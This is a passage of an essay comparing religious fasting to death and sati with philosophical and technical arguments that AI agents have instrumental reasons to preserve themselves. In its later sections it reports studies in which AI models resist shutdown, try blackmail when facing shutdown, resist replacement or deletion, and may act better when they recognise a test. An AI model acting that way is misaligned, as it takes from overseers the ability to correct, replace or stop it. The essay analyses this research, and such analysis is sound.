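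The evidence also comes from inquisitors, who questioned frightened people and wanted to hear about heresy. Many dying people stop eating, whatever their religion. If an old man received the consolamentum, ate nothing more and died, a neighbour might have called it endura even if he had stopped eating only because he was ill. Some historians, including Mark Pegg and R. I. Moore, argue that the inquisitors largely imagined an organised Cathar church. On their view, the testimony about fasts would better describe the customs of a few families than the doctrine of a religion.

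### Sati

With sati, it is often impossible to say whether the widow chose to die. In the *Vishnu Smriti*, one of the law books that Ethics of Suicide reproduces, a widow's duty is either to remain chaste or to follow her husband onto the pyre. She could formally choose to live, but in practice that might mean a life of poverty and contempt in her in-laws' house.

A widow who meant to die announced it publicly, and Caillat notes that she then had to carry out her pledge. People treated her as sacred from the time of the announcement, so she received the honour while she might still change her mind. Critics of public Jain fasts also worry about honouring people this early.

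Defenders of sati have claimed that the widow would join her husband in heaven and bring merit to both families. Few records of the widows' own views survive. History of Dharmaśāstra mentions an inscription of 1073 recording that King Gangeya obtained release at Prayaga together with his hundred wives. It is hard to believe that all hundred decided independently. Even in 1987, when 18-year-old Roop Kanwar died on her husband's pyre in Rajasthan, witnesses disagreed about whether she had gone willingly or men had forced her, and the trials that followed did not settle the question.

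Sati also differs from the other religious deaths in its timing, which depended on when the husband died. The widow's own age, health and spiritual progress made no difference, so a healthy girl could die because her husband had died of a fever.

### What recurs and what is only Jain

| Practice | What death is | What the person expects afterwards | Who and when | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
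| Sallekhana | Accepted result of austerity; closer to a choice if the person was not dying | A better life, but not yet moksha | Monks and lay people near the end of life, with a teacher's consent | Living practice, known mainly through relatives and teachers |
| Prayopavesa at the end of life | Accepted or chosen | Heaven or release | Old or incurably ill people who have finished their duties | Law books, inscriptions, a few well-recorded modern deaths |
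| Fast against a debtor or government | Threat | Makes no difference | People with a grievance | Chronicles; very good for modern cases |
| Early Buddhist deaths | At most a means | No rebirth, if craving has ended | A few gravely ill monks | Legends |
| Chinese self-burning | Offering | Progress towards becoming a Buddha | Mostly monks and nuns, ill or not | Admiring biographies and some critics |
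| Japanese self-mummification | Not death, in the believers' view | Meditation in the same body | A few ascetics after long preparation | Surviving bodies and legends |
| Christian martyrdom | Accepted price of faith | Heaven | Any believer under persecution | Christian accounts and some Roman ones |
| Endura | Accepted price of staying pure | Return to heaven | Believers on their sickbed | Testimony to inquisitors |
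| Sati | Disputed | Heaven with the husband | Widows, when the husband died | Mostly other people's accounts |

Nearly everyone in the table except the hunger strikers expected something better after death. This makes their willingness to die easier to understand, but as Augustine noticed, it also means that a believer who is sure of it might as well die at once. Most of the traditions therefore had rules or arguments to hold people back. Manu told the ascetic to wait for death like a servant, Christians disapproved of volunteers, and Jains pointed out how rare a human birth is. The Chinese monks who burned themselves had the fewest such restraints, and other Buddhists criticised them for it.

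The Indian traditions also tend to judge a chosen death by the person's state of mind. Parasara condemned people who killed themselves out of rage or fear, the Buddha excused a monk who had no craving left, and Pujyapada excused a person without passion.

Other religions share several features that seem unique to sallekhana. Manu also forbade ascetics to want life or death. Hindus mostly reserved fasting to death for people who were old or dying, and Cathars received a rite from a holy man before they stopped eating. Sati also brought public honour and was difficult to turn back from once it had begun.

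Sallekhana is unique mostly in how the Jains organised it. They allowed only one form of chosen death, apart from the emergency exception for monks. They made it the last vow of an ordinary religious life, for householders as well as monks, and gave a teacher the power to refuse it. They also listed faults, including the wish to die, that can spoil a fast even when the person does everything else correctly. None of the other practices combines these rules, and none of the other religious ones is as common today.

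## Why would almost any goal give a reason to stay alive, and where does the reasoning fail?

Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to stay alive, because surviving usually helps the agent achieve it. The reasoning fails when someone else will achieve the goal anyway, when staying alive would do the goal more harm than good, or when the agent can succeed only by ceasing to exist. Few people dispute this argument, but there is disagreement about how common the exceptions are and how much we can infer from it about what a particular agent will do.

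### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His opening example, which Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, is a robot that plays chess. He thought that without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself, and try to acquire resources at other people's expense.

The argument is based on the idea from economics that a rational system chooses the actions it expects to serve its goal best. The robot can't win any more games if someone dismantles it, so it has a reason to prevent this even though nobody programmed it to care about its own existence. Omohundro calls this a drive toward self-protection, meaning a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A careful designer might therefore be able to counteract it.

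The word "drive" can mislead because, as Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will*, it suggests an urge that willpower has to hold back. His counterexample is filing tax returns, which people do for good practical reasons without feeling any urge to. Omohundro's robot likewise protects itself for a practical reason, as the widower does when he takes his heart tablets so that he can finish editing his wife's letters. He would be acting on an urge if he jumped out of the way of a car.

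### Bostrom's "wide range"

Bostrom begins by arguing that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. If he is right, knowing that an agent is intelligent doesn't tell us what it wants.

Bostrom thinks we can still predict some of an intelligent agent's subgoals. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would make success more likely for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His list includes preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and gaining more resources.

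His argument for self-preservation is short:

1. Suppose an agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future.
2. In many situations, if the agent is still around later, it will be able to do things that make the goal more likely.
3. So the agent has an instrumental reason to try to be around later.

The argument doesn't cover a goal that concerns only the present moment, and it applies in many situations but not all. Bostrom concludes only that the agents it covers would care about their survival "to some degree", so other considerations could outweigh survival.

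Elsewhere in the same paper he is less careful and writes of goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue. The version with "a wide range" is easier to defend but predicts less, because it can be true even if many other agents don't pursue those goals.

A program that can copy itself onto another computer loses little when the first computer breaks, because the copy will pursue the same goal. Bostrom thinks keeping the goal is more fundamental for such an agent than keeping any particular body. People tend to see survival as more fundamental because they usually also value it for its own sake.

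An agent may still have a reason to survive after it finishes its task. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep counting them in case it had made a mistake. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent might go on checking forever if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. In practice, even a small downside would soon outweigh the benefit.

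### Comparing the chances

The argument comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the goal comes about if the agent survives, and *q* the chance if it does not. Let *c* be the cost of surviving, measured as the chance of success that the agent gives up in order to survive. Survival is worth pursuing for the sake of the goal when

*p* − *q* > *c*

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the answer depends on the goal.

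| Goal | Chance if the agent survives | Chance if it does not | Cost of surviving | Is survival worth pursuing for this goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a late wife's letters | 80% | 5% | 10 points | Yes, by 65 points |
| See a town's flood wall finished | 97% | 96% | 2 points | No, by 1 point |
| Deflect an asteroid by crashing into it | 0% | 90% | None | No, by 90 points |

The widower's book depends on him because hardly anyone else can read his wife's handwriting. His treatment takes time he could have spent editing, but he gains far more time than he loses.

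The engineer who designed the flood wall has handed over her plans, and the builders now at work no longer need her. An expensive treatment would use up money that she meant to leave to the project. Her goal of getting the wall built therefore gives her a slight reason to refuse the treatment, though she may have much better reasons to accept it, such as wanting to see her grandchildren grow up.

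The third agent is a space probe whose only goal is to knock an asteroid off course by crashing into it. If it swerves to save itself, it fails. The lifelong vow of sallekhana seems to set a goal of this kind, since nobody can complete it and survive.

Whether a goal gives a reason to survive can also change with time. A month before the collision, the probe has a 90% chance of success if it survives the journey and no chance if it doesn't. It should therefore dodge debris as carefully as any other spacecraft, and stop protecting itself only at the end.

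LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes another exception, in which two AIs have the same goal but one is more capable. The weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger one in control. This would make sense only if the weaker AI were getting in the way. If it were merely unnecessary, it would have no reason to destroy itself and little reason to protect itself.

People often overlook what an agent has to do to survive. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between things that would be useful to have and things that are worth trying to get. He says that being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, survival might help an agent a great deal and still not be worth what the agent would have to do to secure it.

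Some people reply that survival would have very few downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes that we know something about its desires. Gallow's answer seems too strong, because some downsides, such as losing time and energy that the agent could have used to pursue its goal, depend on its abilities as well as its desires.

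The comparison also assumes that survival serves a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines this assumption, arguing that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and considers accounts based on probability and on fit. The probability account works well enough for a flood wall, which the town either finishes or doesn't. It works less well for a goal such as being a loyal friend, which people fulfil by how they act and not by bringing about a result.

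### Counting the goals that favour survival

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments in words, while *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about a mathematical model called a Markov decision process. In it, an agent moves between a limited number of states, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the agent's goal favours being there. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

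The theorem most relevant to survival concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Their average reward depends only on where they end up, not on what happens along the way.

Suppose a robot can end up in the kitchen, in the library or switched off, and once it is off it stays off. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six orders. In two of them, being off has the highest reward, so the best policy is to accept shutdown. In the other four, the robot does better by staying on. If the house had nine rooms, being off would have the highest reward in only a tenth of the orders.

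The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes being off the best result, exchanging the reward for being off with the reward for being in the kitchen gives a new function that makes the kitchen best. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least one partner that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown cannot be the majority. Adding more rooms gives each goal that favours shutdown more partners.

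The symmetry assumption is that whatever the agent could do after shutdown has a matching copy among the things it could do by staying on, so that swapping rewards turns one into the other. Many environments meet this condition for agents that care only about average reward, because shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues admit that such symmetries are harder to find for agents that value earlier rewards more than later ones.

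Their example is Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops for good, while a living player can still reach thousands of other final states. Most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score, therefore make it better not to die straight away.

Turner and colleagues treat avoiding shutdown as a kind of power-seeking, because they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent that is off can achieve only the goals that being off satisfies.

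The result doesn't show that a particular agent will resist shutdown. "Most" means most of the ways of rearranging the rewards, counting each way once. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely than others in practice, since designers try to choose good ones. If a designer gives the highest reward to being off, the robot will choose to be off, however many other reward functions would favor staying on.

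The theorems also cover only optimal policies in a finite model, whereas real AI systems rarely act optimally and can't see everything around them. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they didn't prove this.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the argument to trained agents in 2023. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they considered an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, and assumed that it was equally likely to have learned any of the goals consistent with that training. The swapping argument then works again, and most of those goals give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

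Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need to be taught separately not to steal an unattended albino snake. Likewise, an AI model that has learned to respect requests in many situations will probably respect some new requests too. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show how a model will behave when a request conflicts with its task.

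### Desires chosen at random

Gallow reached a less alarming conclusion by a similar route. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about what she wants. To represent this, he picks her desires at random. Each possible way the world could be gets a number for how well it would satisfy her, and three conditions apply:

- We don't expect any one outcome to satisfy her better than any other.
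- For each outcome, her satisfaction is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she likes some outcomes tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Gallow proves that under these conditions, in a single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one action to another as the reverse. If she must choose between staying alive and dying, her random desires are as likely to favour dying as staying alive. He concludes that we shouldn't think she is more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival.

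The result is less surprising than it sounds, because if we knew nothing about what someone wanted, we would have no reason to expect them to choose a future where they were alive over one where they were dead.

Matters change when one choice leads to others. Gallow imagines that Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and she knows them all in advance, the first has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. In general, he finds that if Sia's desires are random, she is more likely to make choices that leave her more choices later.

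This looks much like Turner and colleagues' result. If dying is one of ten prizes and staying alive keeps the other nine available, Sia will probably stay alive.

Gallow warns against treating staying alive and having more choices as the same thing. He describes a game in which an agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or accept a gamble with a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives the gamble, she gets the same choice again. Random desires make her more likely to gamble, because gambling can lead to more choices.

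He is right that keeping options open is not the same as staying alive. But the example depends on an unusual setup in which guaranteed survival leaves Sia with nothing more to decide. Living agents normally have many more choices than dead ones. So in ordinary circumstances, his own result somewhat supports the idea that a random agent would preserve itself, though it gives no support when the choice is an isolated one.

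He also finds that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose actions with more predictable results and, in many decisions, to keep its desires as they are. These biases can make a choice more likely without making it likely, just as someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500 million than 456,034 but unlikely to say either.

The third condition on Sia's desires is hard to accept for real agents. If Sia loves a world with a million paperclips, she will probably also like a world with a million and one. Real goals have patterns like this, and Omohundro's argument depends on them. A robot that wants to win chess games likes nearly all the futures in which it keeps playing well.

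In a related reply to Gallow, Clark argues that if a goal requires an agent to keep running for some time, shutting the agent down early makes the goal less likely to be achieved. This argument doesn't depend on choosing goals at random. It is correct, but it applies only to goals like the widower's book. Clark also concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do if we know the direction of an incentive but not its strength.

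### Thornley's button

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that does not depend on how many goals favour survival. It concerns an agent that can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. As Thorstad explains it, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely.

Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. An agent that values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4 can expect:

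- 7.0 if it leaves the button alone
- 9.4 if it prevents a press
- 4.6 if it causes one

So it prevents a press. If the two values were swapped, it would cause one. Thornley's theorem generalizes this. An agent that prefers what it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably try to cause one.

The theorem treats survival and shutdown alike, so it is consistent with goals that survival would defeat. But it doesn't establish which outcome an agent will prefer, which is the main question.

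Thornley needed six assumptions. Most are standard conditions of rational choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The most debatable assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. A person who would like to stay at a party may still leave when the host asks, because she would be ashamed to hide in the bathroom. An agent with similar scruples about the button wouldn't meet this assumption.

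Thorstad adds that a request to shut down gives the agent new information. If people urgently want to stop it, they may have noticed a danger it missed. He compares this to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but also wants to drop it when told to. An agent that cares about what people want could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop.

The reasoning also fails for an agent built to have no preference between a longer and a shorter existence. Such an agent would care how well it did in the time it had, but not how long that was. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game and showed little preference for longer games.

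Thorstad objects that such agents would pass up a longer game even if it contained far more coins. He is right that this makes them less useful when more time would let them do more good. But it also makes them safe to shut down, and someone who wanted an agent that never resisted shutdown might accept the loss of usefulness.

### One goal among several

Thorstad also has a more basic objection to the argument from instrumental convergence. Bostrom's thesis is about the chance of achieving a goal, but an agent may have several goals that may conflict. Survival can help the agent achieve one of them without serving its goals as a whole.

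A hypothetical robot has two goals, to catalogue a library and to do what the librarian asks. She asks it to switch itself off for good. If it stays on, it has a 90% chance of finishing the catalogue but only a 10% chance of having respected her wishes, since she might change her mind. If it switches off, those chances are 20% and 95%.

When both goals matter equally, switching off is better, with 115 points against 100, but when the catalogue matters twice as much, staying on is better, with 190 against 135. Survival helps with the catalogue, but whether the robot should stay on also depends on its other goals and how much it cares about each.

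Thorstad raises this because people use the argument to show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. To do that, they must show that an agent would resist shutdown even when carrying on would be disastrous. He points out that a disaster would defeat many goals, including any that involve human welfare, so an agent with such goals would have a strong reason to stop.

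The best reply to Thorstad is that good goals may not be enough. Clark, who is not answering Thorstad directly, considers an agent that wants people to be well off. The agent would have no reason to destroy people, but they could interrupt its work by overriding it. It might therefore make an override less likely, perhaps by becoming indispensable or by influencing the few people in charge, without making people in general worse off.

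The reply shows that caring about people's welfare is different from respecting their power to stop you. An agent with several good goals might still resist shutdown if none of them gave enough weight to letting people decide.

But Clark's argument assumes that the agent is certain its goal is right and that nobody's intervention could correct its mistakes. An agent that thinks it might be wrong has a reason to keep people able to stop it, as Clark acknowledges. Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against any general claim that survival serves an agent's goals as a whole, but it doesn't show that agents with benevolent goals will accept shutdown.

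### Agents that want to shut down

If the preference for staying on causes the trouble, designers could try to reverse it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to shut down. Thorstad mentions the paper among the technical responses to the problem.

An agent whose goal is to be shut down would do useful work if people controlled the switch and promised to use it once the work was finished. It would treat the work as a means to shutdown. It would have little reason to seek a long future or to gather more resources than it needed to reach the switch.

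The design could also serve as an alarm. If the agent became able to get around its restrictions, it would use that ability to shut itself down. Its designers would then learn that it was more capable than they had thought, before it had used the ability for anything else.

Even this agent would have a reason to protect itself until it finished the task, if that were the only way to reach the switch. But if an accident destroyed it first, that might count as success, depending on how the designers had defined shutdown.

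The main worry is that the agent might cause harm so that people switch it off. Suppose finishing its task would give it a 70% chance of shutdown, while frightening its operators would give it a 95% chance. If shutdown is all it wants, it will frighten them. Thornley's theorem supports this worry, since an agent that prefers shutdown will try to get the button pressed. He therefore wants agents that try neither to prevent nor to cause a press.

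Goldstein and Robinson think their proposal can overcome this problem. One point in its favour is that an agent that wants to be switched off would need to do only enough harm to make that happen, whereas an agent that wants to stay on has no such stopping point. Operators could also limit the damage by switching off the shutdown-seeking agent at the first sign of trouble.

That defence works best if the agent cares only about shutting down once. If it wants to stay off, it has a reason to make sure nobody can restart it, and this might cause much more harm than a false alarm. Safety also conflicts with usefulness. An agent that can easily reach its switch will use it at once and do no work, but the harder the switch is to reach, the more the agent could gain from threatening people instead.

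### Shutdown tests of AI models

In May 2025, Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models complied nearly every time.

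A larger study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, published in 2026, tested thirteen models in much the same way. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction to comply. Clearer instructions made a large difference:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
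| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Put shutdown before any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

The high rates of resistance without an instruction to allow shutdown fit Bostrom's argument, because the models had a task and shutdown would stop them finishing it. But those rates don't show that the models cared about surviving. The researchers had told them to solve the problems and had given them no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. When the models were also told to allow shutdown, two of the three almost always complied. Grok 4's results are harder to explain this way, since it often resisted until the researchers told it that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else.

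A team at Google DeepMind looked into this ambiguity in 2025. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team gave them clear directions for complying with the shutdown, and also when it explained that a more capable system would replace them. But Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, according to Chin. The two results may not conflict, because the DeepMind team gave the models a better explanation of what it wanted and why.

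Palisade also tested a robot in December 2025. Chin reports that it sometimes resisted shutdown, and that instructions reduced the resistance without ending it.

Newer models have since overtaken all those named in the two maths studies. The best evidence on later models comes from a different test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which a model facing shutdown had a chance to blackmail someone. In May 2026, according to Chin, Anthropic reported that training Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI had cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score at or close to zero. The improvement may be partly specific to the test. In the original study, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning, so a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

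## Does sallekhana count against the claim that agents preserve themselves?

Sallekhana is a counterexample to the claim that every goal gives an agent a reason to stay alive, but it does little to weaken the claim that most goals do, most of the time. Writers on instrumental convergence such as Omohundro, Bostrom and Gallow do not appear to discuss the fast, so extending their work to it is a new argument rather than an established result.

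### Every goal and most goals

Hardly anyone claims that self-preservation is useful for every goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes one of the bolder claims, that it is useful for achieving "almost any other goal". The word "almost" allows for exceptions such as the goal of someone who has taken the lifelong vow and cannot complete it without dying.

Gallow describes another exception, in which Sia, his superintelligent agent, wants only to end her existence and can do so immediately. It would then be irrational for her to try to survive. He also proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. He says this doesn't count against instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what agents are likely to do. He is right, because infinitely many desires can favour each action even if most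 favour the same one, just as infinitely many whole numbers end in seven although most end in another digit.

Exceptions like Sia are easy to invent, but sallekhana shows that a goal need not be built around death to favour it. Sia's only goal is to die, whereas the Jain goal is release from karma. For most of life, the Jain goal gives people reasons to eat, study and look after themselves, and it favours the fast only when their circumstances change. People from ordinary families have also held this goal for many centuries, so the exception is more than a logical possibility.

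Martin, Everitt and Hutter found a different kind of exception in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn about any environment a computer could simulate and that chooses whatever it expects to bring the most reward. They define death as the point after which the agent perceives nothing and does nothing, which affects its choices in the same way as receiving zero reward forever. They prove that a version of the agent that already knows its environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, and will seek it if they are all negative.

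If each day of running brings the agent a reward of 0.6 and death brings zero, the agent stays on. If an engineer then subtracts 1 from every reward, each day brings −0.4 while death still brings zero, so the agent ends itself at the first opportunity. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome would normally not change a choice, but here the subtraction doesn't apply to death. Martin and colleagues warn that no computer could run the agents they study, and that real agents may behave differently.

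Their result makes it harder to say what "most goals" favour, because the answer depends on what the agent compares its life with. But the agent with negative rewards is more like a person in despair, whose suicide Jains condemn, than someone who takes the vow. It has no reason to wait, because every further day is a loss to it, whereas a Jain who thinks of human life as a rare chance to shed karma has a good reason to wait for decades.

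Sallekhana is only one example against the claim about most goals, and a rare one. At least nineteen in twenty Jains die in some other way. Those who take the vow have usually kept themselves alive for a long time first, partly to pursue the same goal of release. On the great majority of days in a devout Jain woman's life, that goal gives her a reason to go on living, so most of her life fits Bostrom's thesis.

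### The same goal at different ages

A simple stopping rule shows how one goal can favour living for decades and then cease to. The rule is only an illustration and comes neither from Jain scripture nor from the literature on AI. Suppose a person who wants to make spiritual progress asks each year whether another year of life would help. Let *g* be the progress they can expect from the year, and *r* the extra risk of a bad death that comes with waiting. For a Jain, a bad death is one in terror or confusion, or after breaking one's vows. Let *C* be the cost of such a death, in the same units as *g*. Living on serves the goal as long as

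*g* > *r* × *C*

The numbers in the table are all invented. A healthy year adds one unit of progress, and a bad death subtracts ten.

| Year | Gain from the year | Extra risk of a bad death | Risk times cost | What the goal favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 2% | 0.2 | Continuing |
| Frail | 0.1 | 30% | 3 | Stopping |

Only the person's health differs between the two rows, while their goal and the harm of a bad death stay the same. This is roughly the merchant's reasoning about his storehouse, put into numbers.

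Nobody could use the rule to decide a real case, because spiritual progress has no unit and nobody can reliably estimate the risk of dying in terror. But the rule helps show what the Jain position depends on. With these gains and risks, the healthy person should continue unless a bad death would be worse than losing fifty healthy years, and the frail person should stop unless it would be less bad than losing a third of one. So two Jains could disagree enormously about how bad such a death is and still agree about both cases.

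The rule gives strange results if a person loses a great deal by dying without the fast. According to Samantabhadra's manual, in Jain's edition, all the virtue a person has built up in this life goes to waste without it. A man with sixty healthy years of progress would then have sixty units to lose. If waiting another year carried a 2% risk of losing them, his expected loss would be 1.2 units, more than the one unit he would gain from another healthy year. Under the rule, he ought to begin the fast while he is perfectly well. Augustine saw a similar problem for Christians who wanted to die before they could sin again. Jains who want to keep the fast for the end of life have a good reason not to take the manual's claim literally.

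The rule also counts only the coming year, which makes it misleading for anyone who might recover. Suppose a seriously ill woman will make 0.1 units of progress this year and has a 10% risk of a bad death, which subtracts one unit. Under the rule, she should stop. But she also has an even chance of recovering and living ten more healthy years, each worth 0.8 units after subtracting that year's risk. With those years included, waiting is worth about 3.1 units to her.

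The reasoning therefore works only if the decline is irreversible, as one reading of Samantabhadra's list requires. Grief or depression can also make a future look empty when it is not, so it is important for someone else to check the person's judgment.

A long record of self-preservation is poor evidence of what an agent will do once survival stops being useful to it. A devout Jain may look after his body for sixty years because staying alive serves his goal of release. A man who valued his life for its own sake would behave much the same, so an observer could reasonably mistake one for the other. The two would act differently only when staying alive no longer served the goal of release.

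### What the believer expects to survive

A Jain might object that people who take the vow give up only a body, and expect the soul, which they regard as their real self, to continue.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) contains a similar idea. It considers whether a robot with AIXI for a brain, let loose in society, would commit suicide. It suggests that the robot probably would if its upbringing had led it to expect heaven, and probably would not if it expected hell. The robot tries to maximize its reward in either case, and only its beliefs about what comes next differ. By Martin and colleagues' definition, the robot that expects heaven does not expect to die at all, because it thinks the rewards will continue.

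If people who planned to take the vow became convinced that there are no souls, a few might still take it because they wanted to die with their vows intact. Most would presumably see no point in it, since karma would have nothing to stick to and there would be no next life to improve. In their case, the fast is evidence of an unusual view about what survives rather than of indifference to survival.

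Whether the fast is still a counterexample depends on what "self-preservation" means. If it means keeping a body alive and able to act, someone who fasts to death has given it up, whatever they believe about souls. This meaning is more useful for predicting behaviour, because other people can see whether an agent keeps itself running but not what it expects to happen after it stops.

If self-preservation means keeping one's real self in existence, the fast is neither an example of it nor an exception to it. Jains believe that souls are eternal, so the soul would continue to exist whether or not the person fasted. A believer therefore can't have a reason to preserve her soul, but she can affect its condition, which the vow is meant to improve.

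Rebirth also differs from a program copying itself to another computer. The copy starts with the same goal, whereas a Jain soul usually begins its next life with no memory of its vows, and it might be born as an animal that cannot keep any. Such a rebirth would be as bad as extinction for a person whose goal was to finish a book. A Jain can accept it because the goal concerns the soul's own karma, and karma the soul has already shed stays shed even when the memory is lost.

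People who chose to die without expecting to exist in some form after death would be harder cases for instrumental convergence. The Buddhist monk Godhika, who expected no rebirth, is the best example among the comparable practices, but his story is a legend. Potti Sriramulu's death on hunger strike is well documented, and his cause did not depend on an afterlife either, but he could have achieved his goal and lived.

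Doctrine may also affect how people feel about death less than one would expect. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who do not believe in a lasting self fear death less. According to *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, they surveyed more than 500 people, including Americans, Hindus, lay Buddhists from India and Bhutan, and Tibetan Buddhists from monasteries in India.

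The Tibetan monastics denied especially strongly that the self continues over time, but they feared death more than any other group. They were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer. Lion's Roar's *Study Suggests Tibetan Buddhist Monastics Have an Above-average Fear of Death* reports that they were particularly afraid of the self being annihilated, even though their philosophy says the self does not exist. Nichols and colleagues speculated that the fear of death might be too instinctive for a philosophical belief to control.

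These groups did not include Jains, whose doctrine of an eternal soul is almost the opposite of the Buddhist one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who fast calmly are calm because of their beliefs about the soul. Years of practicing self-denial may matter more.

### An evolved drive and a learned goal

Much of people's will to live comes from evolution, so their behaviour is hard to interpret as evidence about agents in general. The fact that someone tries to stay alive does little to support instrumental convergence, because the evolved drive would make them try whether or not survival served their goals. A person who keeps the vow of sallekhana despite hunger overrides that drive for the sake of a learned goal. An artificial agent with a similar goal but no such drive would have nothing to override, so it might give up its existence more readily than a person.

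Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that the idea of instrumental convergence treats AI too much like an evolved organism. It says that properly designed systems have conditional goals that people control, so they need not develop any ambition to survive. A machine need not inherit an animal's fear of death, but as Chin explains, the argument for self-preservation depends on survival being useful, not on life being desirable in itself. Conditional goals could answer that argument, but by saying "properly designed", the article assumes that somebody has already worked out how to build systems that have them.

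Another possibility is that today's AI models imitate a drive they never had. *Existential Indifference* (2026) suggests that when models resist shutdown, they are probably repeating a pattern from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive, rather than reasoning that survival is useful. It proposes building AI that, when making plans, never treats its own existence as something it could change. Such a system would resemble the Jain ideal of wanting neither to live nor to die. But a Jain adopts that attitude after decades of looking after the body, whereas a system that had it from the start might not protect itself even when its work depended on doing so.

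In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios to examine what AI agents are protecting when they resist changes to themselves. In each scenario, a simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of episodes. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so resistance is far from universal, even among models built in broadly similar ways. When agents resisted, they gave what would happen to them as a reason 37% of the time, the task 30% and other people 19%.

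Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so they also tested agents that faced restriction instead of permanent deletion. Cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%.

In another scenario, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent (51%).

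Some of what looks like self-preservation in these agents therefore serves another goal, as when the widower takes his heart tablets to finish the book. The cases in which agents cited their own fate are more ambiguous, because the percentages don't show whether the agents were reasoning about goals or imitating people. Still, the method is a good way to find out whether an agent values survival for its own sake. It changes what depends on the agent's survival, much as old age does for a devout Jain, and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes.

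### Protecting the goal without protecting the self

Bostrom also lists keeping one's goals unchanged as a shared subgoal, and sallekhana fits that subgoal much better than it fits self-preservation. A simple case shows why Gallow's agents with random desires tend to keep those desires.

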